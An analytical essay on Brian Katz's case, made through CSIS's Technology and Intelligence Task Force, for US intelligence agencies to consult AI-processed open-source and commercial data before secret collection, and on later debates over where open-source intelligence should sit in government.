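# Brian Katz's case for open-source intelligence in the AI era

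## Who Brian Katz is and what open-source intelligence means

Brian Katz, a former military analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), argued in a series of publications in 2020 and 2021 that US intelligence agencies should treat public and commercial data, processed with artificial intelligence, as a foundation of their work rather than a supplement to secret intelligence. The agencies could then reserve spies, intercepts and secret satellites for information they can't get any other way.

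The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates these agencies, which now number 18 and are known collectively as the intelligence community (IC). Katz writes mainly about what the agencies call strategic intelligence, meaning judgments about foreign governments and threats written for the president and other senior officials.

### Katz's career

Katz came to the subject after years of writing such judgments. According to his profile at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington, he spent a decade at the CIA, where he analyzed foreign militaries and led a team of analysts, and also served at the Pentagon as country director for Syria. The decade seems to include the Pentagon posting. CNAS's *Brian Katz*, a 2017 biography from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, lists six years of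 intelligence analysis before that posting. During those years he covered Eastern Europe and Russia, South Asia and the Levant, and served several tours overseas advising American officers and diplomats. In the Syria job, which was a policy role, he advised defense officials on the war and on the campaign against the Islamic State, and represented the Pentagon in ceasefire negotiations.

From 2018 to 2021 Katz was a fellow at CSIS, where he directed the research behind the publications discussed here. He then joined the Biden administration as a senior policy adviser, first to the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security (2021–22) and later to the under secretary for research and engineering (2023). In 2022 he also served on active duty with the Navy Reserve as senior intelligence officer for SEAL teams in the Indo-Pacific. He has since done his reserve work at the Defense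 Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, where he leads partnerships between technology companies and the intelligence agencies.

Katz has returned to CSIS as a non-resident adjunct fellow. His CSIS profile also lists him as a Sloan fellow at Stanford's business school, but the profile is undated, and that fellowship may have ended. In his most recent publication, a May commentary for CNAS (2026), he argued that many defense start-ups can now reach production, but far fewer win the lasting place in military budgets they need to keep going. Much of Katz's career since 2021 has gone into helping the government buy what private companies make, so his 2020–21 argument is best read as that of an advocate with inside experience.

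### The task force behind the publications

All four publications came out of the CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force, a 12-month project on how the agencies could use AI, cloud computing, advanced sensors and data analytics. The final report, CSIS's *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), lists the task force's members and describes its methods. The co-chairs were Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Stephanie O'Sullivan, formerly the second-ranking official at ODNI. The 12 commissioners were nearly all former senior officials, including a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former acting director of the CIA. Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, was one of the few from academia.

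Haines left at the end of July 2020, about halfway through the task force's work, and became Director of National Intelligence in January 2021. The task force addressed its main recommendations to "the new director of national intelligence", so they went to its former co-chair. She had left well before the final report appeared, so its recommendations can't be assumed to be hers.

The research ran in three phases of three months each: collection (gathering information), analysis (working out what it means) and distribution (getting the result to the people who need it). In each phase, CSIS staff reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, and presented initial findings to a formal meeting of commissioners and outside specialists. They held several dozen interviews and "deep-dive" briefings in all. Congressional staff and officials from ODNI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and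 the NGA contributed. More than a dozen companies gave briefings, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Primer AI.

This is a good way to learn what well-placed people think, but it doesn't reliably show whether a given tool works, because the task force ran no trials of its own. Its finding that there is no shortage of useful technology rests largely on the word of people who build it or who used to run the agencies that might buy it. The task force recognized this gap and recommended, among other things, forecasting tournaments in which a team using only open sources would compete against forecasts drawn mainly from classified ones.

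The money came from Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse Corporation and Thomson Reuters Special Services (TRSS). Booz Allen is one of the largest contractors to US intelligence agencies. Redhorse sells data and technology services to defense and intelligence customers, and TRSS sells data and research to federal agencies. Rebellion Defense, then a start-up, made AI software mainly for the military. All four worked in a market that would grow if the agencies followed the task force's advice. Booz Allen promotes *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* on its website as "practical advice" for the agencies. This doesn't show that the sponsors shaped the conclusions, and CSIS disclosed the funding in the report, but it is a reason to look for support for those conclusions from people who have no financial interest in them.

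### The four publications

Katz wrote three short briefs, published by CSIS, while the project was under way. *The Intelligence Edge*, dated April 17, 2020, sets out the opportunities and dangers that the task force meant to study. *The Collection Edge*, of July 13, covers how new technology could change intelligence gathering and processing. *The Analytic Edge*, of October 9, is about the analysts who combine the results. It describes the analyst of 2020 as working with several separate message queues on the screen, shared drives that do not connect and spreadsheets kept by hand, and the description reads like a former analyst's complaint. The distribution phase had no brief, and its findings went straight into the final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, of January 2021, which covers all three phases and makes more than 100 recommendations. Katz wrote that report too, but on behalf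 of the task force, and the recommendations are the group's.

Katz's case for open-source intelligence grew as the project went on, which helps explain why it is scattered across the four texts. In April he treated open sources as one of four kinds of collection. The research question for the July brief mentioned only satellite imagery, intercepted signals and human sources. The October text included a passage on work that analysts could hand over to AI tools drawing on open sources, such as daily summaries of a conflict. The final report gave the topic its own section, in which the task force called for rethinking open-source intelligence as "a cornerstone of U.S. intelligence".

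Katz was also writing about AI as it was in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. He had in mind software that recognizes objects in images, transcribes and translates speech, sorts reports by relevance and writes short summaries.

### What the terms mean

Intelligence agencies divide collection into disciplines, each called an "INT". To see how they differ, suppose the White House wants to know whether a hostile state is about to invade its neighbor.

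Human intelligence, or HUMINT, includes information that a clerk in a foreign defense ministry agrees to pass to a CIA officer. Signals intelligence, or SIGINT, includes a telephone call between two generals that the NSA intercepts. Geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, includes an NGA analyst's count of tanks in a picture from a government satellite. The agencies call their most capable, costly and secret means of gathering intelligence "exquisite" collection.

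Publicly available information (PAI) is material anyone can access, such as news reports, broadcasts, public records, or a video posted by a villager who filmed tanks on a railway wagon near a border. Commercially available information (CAI) is material that private companies sell to any paying customer, such as satellite photographs of the same railway yard, shipping records and phone location data.

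US agencies now use the term open-source intelligence, or OSINT, for intelligence that comes only from public or commercial information and answers a specific need. The video and the picture are not yet OSINT. "Data is not intelligence," as Katz put it in the July brief for CSIS. An analyst produces OSINT by matching the buildings in the video to those in the commercial picture, working out when the video and picture were taken, and reporting that a tank brigade reached the border on Tuesday.

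The last step is all-source analysis, in which an analyst considers the report on the brigade together with the generals' call, the clerk's account and a cable from the embassy, and judges how likely an invasion is. Secret sources remain valuable because film of tanks shows that an army could attack, but perhaps only the call or the clerk can reveal whether anyone has decided to. The task force granted in its final report for CSIS that an intercept or a human source may be the only way to learn an adversary's plans and intentions.

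These terms overlap more than the example suggests. A commercial satellite picture is open-source material because of how an agency gets it and geospatial material because of what it shows, so two agencies could each claim the work. The task force's final report counts commercial imagery as OSINT in one passage but treats "commercial GEOINT" as separate from open-source material in another. Its glossary has entries for deep learning and synthetic biology but none for OSINT. The unclear definition matters for Katz's argument because reading foreign newspapers and buying phone location data differ greatly in cost and in their effects on privacy, so an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

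### From radio monitoring to the Open Source Enterprise

The American government was doing open-source work before it had a CIA. In 1941 it set up a service, at first under the Federal Communications Commission, to record and translate foreign radio broadcasts. The service passed to the new CIA after the war and became known as the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS). For decades, as Emily Harding recounts in CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, the agencies used this early form of OSINT largely for translations of the foreign press and insights from "gray literature" (material such as technical reports that circulates outside ordinary publishing). In October 1962, Washington learned from a public Radio Moscow broadcast, picked up by the American monitors, that Khrushchev would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

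After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, the government rebuilt the service. In 2005 FBIS became the core of a new Open Source Center, which the CIA ran but which reported to the Director of National Intelligence. Ten years later the CIA absorbed the center into its new Directorate of Digital Innovation and renamed it the Open Source Enterprise, though the task force still used the older name in 2021. By then the raw material had changed greatly. The monitors of 1941 had a limited number of stations to follow, but their successors faced social media, commercial satellites and data sets too large for any staff to read. AI is part of the argument because of that volume.

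Even so, the Open Source Enterprise remained a unit within a single CIA directorate. The other main disciplines have much stronger organizations behind them: the NSA for signals, the NGA for imagery and mapping, and the CIA's clandestine service for human sources. The task force noted this contrast in its final report, and none of its commissioners thought the arrangement was right.

Part of the explanation is probably the nature of the work. Intercepting signals or flying secret satellites takes expensive equipment and special legal powers, which a government has good reason to put in one place. Governments didn't have to centralize open-source work in the same way, because any agency with a few linguists and some subscriptions could start doing it. According to Harding, each agency had a small OSINT operation serving its own customers before ODNI was created in 2004. Those operations survived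 the reform. ODNI was given a coordinating role, while on several topics a single agency took the lead as "functional manager" for the rest. The CIA is the functional manager for OSINT. Harding describes this division as a compromise, intended to avoid duplicate bureaucracies without stripping the existing agencies of their powers.

Harding writes that Congress funded open-source work generously in some years and poorly in others, and the agencies expanded and cut it accordingly. Supervisors also told new analysts "don't chase CNN," because there was no point in repeating, more slowly, a story the press already had. That was reasonable advice while open sources mostly meant the news, but it also taught analysts to assume their customers already had public information and to see secrets as their own contribution.

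## Katz's case for consulting open sources first

Katz argues that the old advice not to chase CNN now puts analysts at a disadvantage. An analyst who sets public information aside and waits for secrets may answer the president's question too late, after someone outside government has answered it.

### The premises

In the July CSIS brief, Katz wrote that the agencies collect far more data, secret and open, than their analysts can process. In the October CSIS brief, he quoted an admission in ODNI's own AI initiative that the pace of new data "long ago exceeded our collective ability to understand it". By 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, the NGA alone was taking in 70,000 new data points a second. But volume alone is only a reason to give analysts better software, not a reason for them to look at open sources before secret ones.

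The case for consulting open sources first rests on speed. A case officer may need days to arrange a safe meeting with a source, while a bystander can post a video within minutes. The task force wrote in the final CSIS report that clandestine collection inevitably lags, so the first insights into an event will often come from open sources. In October, Katz had described how analysts owed policymakers daily updates on conflict zones, but classified reporting arrived too late, so the updates were "just summaries of media and other OSINT reports". If that is right, the agencies were already depending on open sources for some of their routine work, and using trained analysts to summarize them.

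Open sources have also become better. In the April CSIS brief, Katz expected the spread of private satellites to greatly improve commercial imagery and some commercial signals collection. In July, he wrote that high-end collection no longer belonged only to the American agencies and their foreign rivals. He suggested that the agencies could hand some collection, processing and basic analysis to companies and point their most advanced platforms at harder targets. The April brief similarly suggested that open data on security, politics and economics could free the CIA's few case officers to pursue what is truly secret.

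Meanwhile, secrets are getting harder to obtain and keep. One participant told the task force to expect a "vanishingly short shelf-life of secrets", because hacks and leaks can expose an expensive collection system and cameras can expose an officer. In CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, Emily Harding describes how, after an attack on a member of Hamas in Dubai, investigators used camera footage, travel records and phone records to identify the Israeli operatives within a month. With AI, Harding writes, a security service could use one picture of a suspected case officer to trace that person's movements over ten years. Because collecting secrets is becoming harder and riskier, it makes sense to check first whether open sources already have the answer.

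Katz's boldest claim, made in October, was a prediction that any trained and equipped organization would be able to analyze current events about as well as the agencies do, faster and at a fraction of the cost. The task force repeated the prediction in January without limiting it to current events. It was also inconsistent about the timing, writing in one passage that outsiders already match classified work for timeliness, relevance and accuracy, in another that they "will be able to", and in the executive summary that they "could". The task force had no trial to show which of these claims was true.

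The last step in the argument, that officials make decisions on their own timetable, needs much less proof. The task force expected the agencies' standards to keep their reports good, but warned that a good report has no effect if it arrives after the decision. It had in mind fast-moving events such as sudden mass protests, outbreaks of disease and perhaps military movements. An official who must decide on Thursday will use whatever is available then, even if the CIA could have delivered something better a week later. Speed matters less for long-term questions, such as how far a foreign weapons program will get in ten years.

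### The revised intelligence cycle

The task force used these premises to propose a change of procedure. The traditional intelligence cycle has five steps: an agency tasks its collectors, they collect, specialists process the material, analysts work out what it means, and the agency delivers the result. In the final CSIS report, the task force complained that agencies start this cycle automatically when a policymaker asks a question, questioning human sources, intercepting communications and booking satellite time without first considering whether they need to.

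That made sense during the Cold War, when the agencies had little information on file compared with the number of questions they received. Now an answer may already be in their files, or in public or commercial data. The task force also thought that drawing the cycle as a straight line encourages linear thinking, though it admitted that in practice analysts and collectors go back and forth.

Its revised cycle adds a search between asking a question and tasking collectors to answer it. The agency first looks for a full or partial answer in its existing holdings, then in open sources and other unprotected data. It uses secret assets only after that search, and reserves them for the most persistent gaps, such as the hostile plans and intentions of foreign governments and armed groups. The task force expected this to save money, put fewer people in danger and sometimes uncover information that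 nobody would have thought to request from a spy.

### A hypothetical case: protests that might become a civil war

One question Katz used in the October CSIS brief was whether mass protests in "country X" would descend into civil war. Every other detail in this example is invented. Suppose the White House asks the question on a Monday, while it considers whether to evacuate the American embassy.

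Under the old cycle, the request goes straight to the collectors. The CIA station contacts its source in the interior ministry, the NSA goes after the generals' phones, and a government satellite photographs the main barracks. The source can't safely meet anyone until the following week because of checkpoints all over the capital. The intercepts wait for one of the few linguists who know the dialect. Meanwhile, the analyst writes a daily summary of the news. The full assessment takes ten days, but the White House orders the evacuation on the fourth day.

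Under the revised cycle, the analyst spends Monday reviewing information that is already available. The agency's files contain an 18-month-old report of a feud between the army chief and the president's son. Software gathers local posts and broadcasts, translates them and groups the videos by place. A commercial satellite picture shows that a brigade has left its barracks outside the second city. By Tuesday morning the analyst can report that the protests have spread from three cities to eleven, that police in two of them have stopped making arrests, and that the brigade is moving. None of this shows whether the army chief would order soldiers to fire on the crowds or whether they would obey, so the agency sends those questions to the CIA station and the NSA.

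The source still can't meet anyone until the following week, but under the revised cycle the White House knows more on the fourth day and the source eventually gets a more precise question. The analyst could have guessed on Monday that the army chief's intentions would matter, but the agency lost a day before asking about them because it searched open sources first. The task force didn't say how long that search should last or who decides that it has failed. When an agency already knows that it will need a secret answer, it would do better to start both searches at once, though it would then save less.

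### What the software is meant to do

Most of the tools Katz describes would help the analyst get through that first Monday. In the October CSIS brief, software first ranks incoming reports by importance and learns the analyst's interests, much as a shopping site does. Katz imagined it recommending a report from a human source to an analyst who had liked a certain intercept. Other tools translate and summarize foreign text, label each report with its time, place and people, and file it in a reference database that updates itself.

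Katz also wanted software to find things that a person reading one report at a time would miss. One method maps the links between people, organizations and places, which could show, for instance, that the same few groups are organizing protests in several cities. Another learns what is normal and flags departures from it. Analysts would set "tripwires", such as a certain number of vehicles leaving a base, and the software would alert them when one was crossed. Katz thought this might catch the small daily changes that add up to a strategic surprise.

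In Katz's account, tools that monitor public data for signs of unrest or disease would alert analysts, give them a quick first assessment, and show them where to point classified collection. So open sources would come first partly because they can make secret collection more accurate. The July CSIS brief describes a similar arrangement among technical systems, in which a detection by one sensor automatically directs another to the same spot.

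Katz also suggested more ambitious uses. Software could look for reports that contradict an analyst's draft, including ones the analyst had dismissed, to guard against bias and groupthink. He thought the agencies had a mixed record on long-range political and economic forecasts, and that advanced open-source tools might "supplement or even substitute for" their analysts in making them.

Katz reported in July 2020 that the agencies were already using AI to label images and video, and that their language tools were moving from transcription and translation to summaries. Summaries of open sources have since become routine. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that uses large language models to summarize large amounts of open-source material and includes a chatbot for analysts.

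### Machines for the "what", people for the "why"

In the October CSIS brief, Katz broke questions like the White House's into five parts and judged how much technology could contribute to each. He didn't expect software to answer the White House's question.

| Part of the question | In the protest example | Katz's view in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Where are the crowds, the police and the brigade? | Technology helps most here |
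| What is its impact? | Are ministries, ports and banks still working? | Technology can help detect and measure it |
| Why is it happening? | What do the protesters and the army chief want? | Mainly a job for human experts |
| What is the outlook? | Will the army split? | Technology may help more as it improves |
| What does it imply for US policy? | Should the embassy close? | A job for human analysts |

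He concluded that the agencies would lose much of their advantage in reporting current events. He argued that being a slightly better "classified CNN" would not justify their cost, and that their value would lie in explaining motives, prospects and consequences. The task force was less ready to give up reporting news. In January it proposed live video broadcasts in which analysts would comment on events as they happened.

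Katz's ideal analyst uses AI and open sources to learn what is happening, and secret intelligence and historical knowledge to learn why. This combines two distinctions, between open and secret sources and between "what" and "why", that don't always match. Protesters often explain their reasons in public, so part of the "why" is in open sources. And it may take a spy to find out what a government is building inside a mountain.

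The division of work between machines and people has also shifted since 2020. A language model can now write a fluent explanation of a general's motives, which the software Katz knew could not. Katz allowed for this when he wrote that AI might become better at identifying what drives foreign leaders. But if nothing in the public record shows what the general intends, a model's explanation is still a guess, even if the model has read the whole record.

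### Culture as the main obstacle

One of the three key findings of the task force's final CSIS report was that the primary obstacle to agencies using open sources more "is not technology, it is culture". Analysts prefer classified reports when they form judgments and are skeptical of open ones. Agencies fall back on their own secret collection because they already have it, know where it came from and know how far to trust it. The task force called this a "false comfort" because it can lead agencies to miss information available only in open sources.

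In the October CSIS brief, Katz had suggested that analysts might be the greatest barrier to adopting AI. He also partly blamed managers. New technology takes years to produce results, but managers usually stay in a post for only two or three, so they have little reason to spend time and money on something that might fail. Collectors were attached to traditional spycraft, and one expert told the task force of a "romanticism" about it.

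Some support for this comes from outside the task force. In *Debating Open Source*, Favere (2024), a CIA open-source specialist, cites a 2018 study from RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. The RAND researchers argued that agencies often treat open-source material "as another stovepipe", meaning one more separate channel, when it should feed into all their analysis. Favere also quotes Katz's warning in the April 2020 brief that part of the challenge to US intelligence would come from the agencies themselves. But Favere adds that few prominent advocates of change have worked as open-source officers. Katz had been a military analyst, so he knew open-source work mainly as a customer.

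It is hard to test whether culture is to blame, because resistance to change can look like good judgment. Katz acknowledged in October that small gains might not justify the time analysts would spend learning a new tool, and that they were being offered too many tools that didn't suit their work. An analyst who ignores a poor tool is behaving sensibly, and Favere regards some of the leadership's hesitation as healthy. Procurement rules also cause delays that have little to do with anyone's attitude to secrets. One software company told the task force that it waited ten months for a contract it had won to take effect. Another reported two and a half years between the agency's first statement of requirements and the first delivery. These examples don't show that culture was the cause, though the task force believed it was behind many such problems.

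### The limits Katz concedes, and the evidence he had

Katz was fairly modest about what AI could do. In April he warned that it offered no "silver bullets", and the October CSIS brief has a long section on its limits. Open data might grow so fast that even analysts with good software couldn't keep up. Much of strategic analysis depends on intuition and cultural knowledge that nobody has defined precisely enough for a machine. Katz wrote that analysts can't trust or use a finding if they can't see how software reached it. He also warned of fabricated material.

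Other limits were more practical. A technology company can pay outsiders to label the examples its software learns from, but only people with security clearances can label classified ones. Commercial data also raises doubts because, as Katz noted in the July CSIS brief, companies often build their data sets from contributions by anonymous people around the world and don't reveal how their models work. And the agencies struggled to move material from the low side, their unclassified networks, to the high side, where analysts do most of their work. This last problem may matter most for the revised cycle, because an analyst who has to change computers to search open sources will probably do it less often, whatever the official procedure.

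Katz and the task force documented much less than they predicted. They had good evidence that analysts were overloaded and that agencies bought software slowly, and they cited tools already in use. The Covid-19 pandemic also served as a large unplanned trial, in which the task force observed that many intelligence staff sent home could still produce useful work with open sources and unclassified networks. Almost all their other claims, including that outsiders can match the agencies, rest on the opinions of the experts they consulted.

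They had no data comparing open and secret sources on the same questions. When it proposed its forecasting tournaments, the task force wrote that accuracy "should become an empirical matter rather than just a speculative one". It cited head-to-head tests in which the agencies' internal prediction market beat traditional analysis. Those tests compared ways of combining people's judgments, so they can't show whether open or secret sources were more useful.

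The missing comparison seriously weakens the claim that outside firms can match the agencies, but it matters less for the revised cycle. To justify consulting open sources first, Katz only needs to show that they take little effort to check and are sometimes good enough. His account of the daily conflict updates partly shows this.

CSIS presented the final report at an online event on January 14, 2021. Katz doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about open-source intelligence since then, perhaps partly because he went to work at the Pentagon that year, so his public case dates from 2020–21. Others have continued to make similar arguments. Randy Nixon, a former director of the Open Source Enterprise, has argued that tools like OSIRIS allowed OSINT to become "the INT of first resort", according to The Cipher Brief. A more recent Cipher Brief column, *From Secrets to Sensors*, calls for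 open-source data to drive modern intelligence and warns that intelligence agencies must help modernize military technology if they want to remain relevant to commanders and policymakers.

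## Where open-source work should sit in government

Agencies that consult open sources first need someone to collect, buy, translate and check the material. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, part of the Directorate of Digital Innovation, does much of this work. The task force had hoped to avoid what it called "box-moving", a reform that redraws the organization chart and changes little else. But by the time it wrote the final CSIS report, it had decided that open-source work couldn't reach its potential where it was.

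### Seven functions and three possible homes

The task force first listed seven functions for an open-source body:

- supply material for classified assessments and help steer secret collection;
- write finished intelligence of its own at the unclassified level;
- serve readers who seldom see intelligence, such as local police, technology companies and voters;
- build assessments jointly with foreign services, including those of Israel, South Korea and Japan;
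- speak to the public for the intelligence community, more often than the annual threat assessment does;
- try out new software before the agencies use it on secret material;
- recruit people near technology centers, and give them work while they wait for security clearances.

These functions have conflicting needs. A body that supplies analysts with material needs to be close to the secret agencies, while one that addresses voters who distrust those agencies might do better at a distance. The task force didn't rank the seven functions, which probably made it harder to agree on where to put them.

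One of the three options the task force considered was for Congress to create an independent Open Source Intelligence Agency, which would have been the intelligence community's 18th member at the time. The task force thought such an agency could perform most or all of the open-source functions while staying in touch with daily classified work. But the government would have to build it almost from scratch, and even an independent agency might struggle among colleagues who prefer secret intelligence.

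Moving open-source work to the State Department would put it under policymakers who already rely on unclassified information, and would make it easier to deal with companies and universities. But intelligence analysts might ignore a center outside their daily routine. The task force was inconsistent about this option, first describing the center as staying inside the intelligence community and then objecting that it would be outside.

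The last possibility was a center under ODNI, modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center. It could serve every agency without belonging to any of them, and ODNI already led the community's work on innovation and public outreach. But ODNI's job is to coordinate, and this center would collect, analyze and distribute intelligence itself.

The group could not agree on any of the three, and instead recommended that ODNI and Congress commission a study of the whole open-source mission (R25). In the meantime, it wanted ODNI to name a lead official to get open sources into the agencies' everyday work (R26). It also recommended that, whatever the study concluded, the intelligence community open unclassified offices near technology hubs, starting with the San Francisco Bay Area (R27).

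Two other recommendations needed no reorganization. The CIA's analysts would set up an "AI-OSINT Red Cell", a small team with modern software and its own data scientists, to try open-source methods on a hard problem such as foreign disinformation (R10). The task force expected a visible success to "recruit converts faster than any paper or speech". Agencies would also give analysts access to open-source reporting in their classified workspaces, so they could search it without switching computers (R11).

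### Four designs from a CIA roundtable

In June 2024, the CIA's study center brought together about two dozen open-source specialists from the intelligence agencies and the private sector to discuss where open-source work should sit in government. *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024) describes four designs that speakers presented there. The organizers had asked each speaker to argue their case as strongly as possible, so the positions may be more extreme than the speakers' own views.

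| Design | Speaker | How it would work | Cost and staff | An objection raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger federated system | Emily Harding, CSIS | Agencies keep their own units, and the Open Source Enterprise leads a common strategy | More money and people; no figure | Informal authority is too weak, and agencies raid open-source budgets |
| Public-private consortium | Kristin Wood, start-up founder and former CIA officer | A nonprofit finds data and tools, vets sources and sets prices | About $20 million to run at first; 20–30 private staff and a few officials | A small body would have little effect |
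| Privatization | Sam Gordy, Janes | Companies do nearly all collection and analysis, and agencies concentrate on secrets | Fewer officials but more funds; no figure | Profits could cancel the savings, and government would lose its impartial experts |
| New agency | William Usher, former CIA executive | One agency controls open-source purchases, standards and training | 2,000–3,000 people; more than $1 billion | A long disruption, and agencies lose the ability to suit their own needs |

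Gordy runs the American business of Janes, which sells open-source intelligence to governments, so he was arguing for a larger market for his own company.

The costs aren't directly comparable. Wood's $20 million would cover running the consortium but seems to leave out most of the data the agencies would buy through it. Usher's agency would take some of its staff from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), so the additional cost would be lower than the stated cost.

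Supporters of both designs expected savings from buying data centrally. Usher argues that agencies often pay several times for the same data. But Randy Nixon, then head of the Open Source Enterprise, and Brad Ahlskog, the head of DIA's open-source center, said earlier attempts to lower prices this way had achieved little. They also said they already couldn't afford all the commercial data the agencies wanted. Both had experience buying such data, so their doubts deserve more weight than the supporters' forecast of savings.

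Harding and Usher disagreed most clearly about money. Usher thought a separate agency was the surest way to get OSINT proper funding, while Harding thought a new agency would be no more likely than the existing units to get enough. Jason Barrett, the community's OSINT executive, called 2010 to 2020 a "lost decade" for open-source budgets, and Nixon said the budgets had been falling while the amount of information grew rapidly. The falling budgets count against the existing system, but they don't show that a new agency would do better. Barrett and Nixon also acknowledged that agencies may record some open-source spending under other headings, such as data procurement, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

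The participants agreed that the overall intelligence budget was unlikely to grow and that money for OSINT would therefore have to come from other disciplines. They did not say which ones, though one joked about forgoing a satellite.

The speakers agreed more about leadership. They all wanted a strong champion for OSINT and thought the CIA director had too many other duties to be one. Even Harding, who defended the federated system, suggested changing the arrangement that the task force had rejected, either by making the Open Source Enterprise a full CIA directorate or by creating a Senate-confirmed post at ODNI.

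Daniel Richard, a senior official in the directorate that houses the Open Source Enterprise, defended that arrangement. In *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, Richard (2024) estimated that a reorganization would take six months to a year to clarify roles and build new structures, and argued that the country could not spare that time in its competition with China. His directorate stood to lose the unit in a reorganization. More than two years have also passed since the roundtable, longer than the disruption he feared. But recruiting thousands of people for a new agency could take much longer than drawing up its structure.

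### A new agency, inside or outside the community

*The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency* (Usher, 2024) sets out the design in more detail. The CIA's study center requested the article, which was meant to argue only this side. It proposes a 19th member of the intelligence community that would find, buy and share data for the others to analyze. The model is the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites but leaves most analysis of their pictures to other agencies. The new agency's director would report to the Director of National Intelligence, replace the CIA director as functional manager for OSINT, and have the power to approve, change or block other agencies' data purchases.

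At first the agency would write no assessments. Usher hoped this would prevent a fight with existing analysts over access to policymakers, who in his experience rarely ask for unclassified assessments anyway. But he also wanted the agency to develop its own analysis later, on subjects such as politics and economics, so waiting would only postpone the fight. Until then, the agency would not write unclassified intelligence, one of the task force's main functions, though the CIA and DIA open-source units already do.

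Others have wanted more independence. Gauthier (2025) argued in *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security* for an independent agency within the executive branch. Chris Rasmussen, an NGA officer who created Tearline, a public website for open-source reports, wanted the agency outside the intelligence community altogether. In a 2023 column that Favere quotes, Rasmussen argued that the community will always put classified programs first, while an outside agency could spend its entire budget on open-source or unclassified work. The Cipher Brief's *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances* supports a similar plan and cites some history. Since the late 1980s, outside studies have reached much the same conclusion, that the agencies favored classified information and failed to integrate open sources. The Army commissioned a study of how to improve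 its own open-source work in 1998.

If those studies are right, more calls to integrate open sources are unlikely to work. Rasmussen (2024), in *How the Intelligence Community Has Held Back Open-Source Intelligence*, goes further and objects to the language of integration itself. Rasmussen argues that words such as "foundational", "enhancement" and "tipping" (using one source to direct another) treat OSINT as an ingredient of secret work, and points out that nobody developed signals intelligence to "enhance" imagery.

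This criticism applies to the task force's final report, in which Katz wrote that OSINT should be "a foundational INT" and could steer classified collection. It is only partly fair, because the same passage puts OSINT "on par with" secret sources, and the task force also wanted finished intelligence based on open sources alone. But in Katz's revised cycle, the open-source search is mainly used to answer part of a question and find the gaps for spies to fill, and it doesn't have to produce its own document.

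Rasmussen would require analysts to work first on unclassified networks, using only open sources to write an official report, and then add a classified annex to fill the gaps. They could share the report with allies and cite it as they cite an intercept. ODNI would host the series of reports, so this reform wouldn't need a new agency. Rasmussen also thinks it wouldn't need many new people at first. Five large American news organizations together employ roughly 10,000 to 13,000 reporters and editors. Rasmussen estimates that the intelligence community has tens of thousands of analysts, some of whom could move to open-source work.

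### Is culture the problem?

Rasmussen also thinks culture, the task force's preferred explanation, is too vague. He argues that the specific problems are that OSINT has no flagship publication and that agencies do most of their open-source work within the classified world. A roundtable participant gave Pulju an example of a small rule that can be mistaken for an attitude but would be much easier to change than a culture. Templates for citing sources in the President's Daily Brief encourage analysts to list only a few, and favor reports that an agency has formally issued. Many open-source reports don't qualify, so analysts cite a few secret ones.

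Favere argues instead that leaders hesitate because nobody has stated the mission need clearly enough to justify the expense and disruption of a major change. Advocates agree that OSINT is useful but have had trouble explaining what it would do for each mission. Practitioners still disagree about how much to process data before passing it on, and whether their craft should center on data analysis or on knowledge of languages, media and culture.

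The task force's seven functions partly support this point, since they describe what an open-source body could do but not which failures it would prevent or which function should come first when money is short. Favere still ends the article by urging the community's OSINT leaders to force a decision rather than wait for a better explanation, since wider understanding "will never come without top-down guidance".

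Favere sorts the public debate into three camps. One would outsource OSINT, another would strengthen it within the existing agencies, and a third would create a new agency. Favere puts the CSIS authors in the second. That placement fits the task force's proposals for a Red Cell, an interim lead and better access to data, which would all work through existing agencies. It doesn't fit the section on organization, which listed an independent agency as one of three options and proposed a study that would consider it.

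Part of the confusion comes from combining the task force with later CSIS work. Favere's evidence includes papers by Harding and Jake Harrington, neither of whom is on the task force's member list. One of the commissioners, Amy Zegart, had called for an independent agency in a 2019 article with former acting CIA director Michael Morell, which Favere cites as an example of the third camp. More accurately, the task force wanted OSINT to stay within the intelligence community and did not decide whether it needed its own agency.

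### What the agencies adopted

ODNI and the CIA chose something close to Harding's design. In the IC OSINT Strategy for 2024–2026, released in March 2024, they called OSINT "the INT of first resort" but left the CIA director in charge as functional manager. Pulju summarizes the strategy's four aims as coordinating data purchases and sharing the results, managing open-source collection jointly, developing new tools, and training a workforce with common standards. The CIA also leads a committee of agencies that tries to prevent duplicate purchases and has built an inventory of open-source tools.

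The phrase "INT of first resort" is older than the strategy. According to Rasmussen, a 2006 directive was meant to give OSINT that status, but the intelligence community rescinded the directive in 2012. Wood told the roundtable that OSINT wouldn't be the INT of first resort unless the agencies funded it that way.

Barrett's post as OSINT executive resembles the lead role proposed in R26, though the task force meant its lead to serve only until a study had settled where open-source work belonged. Avril Haines, the task force's former co-chair, was Director of National Intelligence during Barrett's tenure, but there is no direct evidence that the recommendation led to the post, and many people were calling for stronger OSINT leadership at the time.

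### Congress in 2025 and 2026

The House Intelligence Committee created a subcommittee on open-source intelligence in 2025, chaired by Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican. The subcommittee is responsible for the intelligence community's open-source programs, policies and budget authorization, according to the committee's *Open-Source Intelligence (OSINT) Subcommittee* page. That April, four companies told members what they could offer the agencies, as the committee reported in *OSINT Subcommittee Chair Wagner Holds Industry Roundtable on Open Source Intelligence* (2025).

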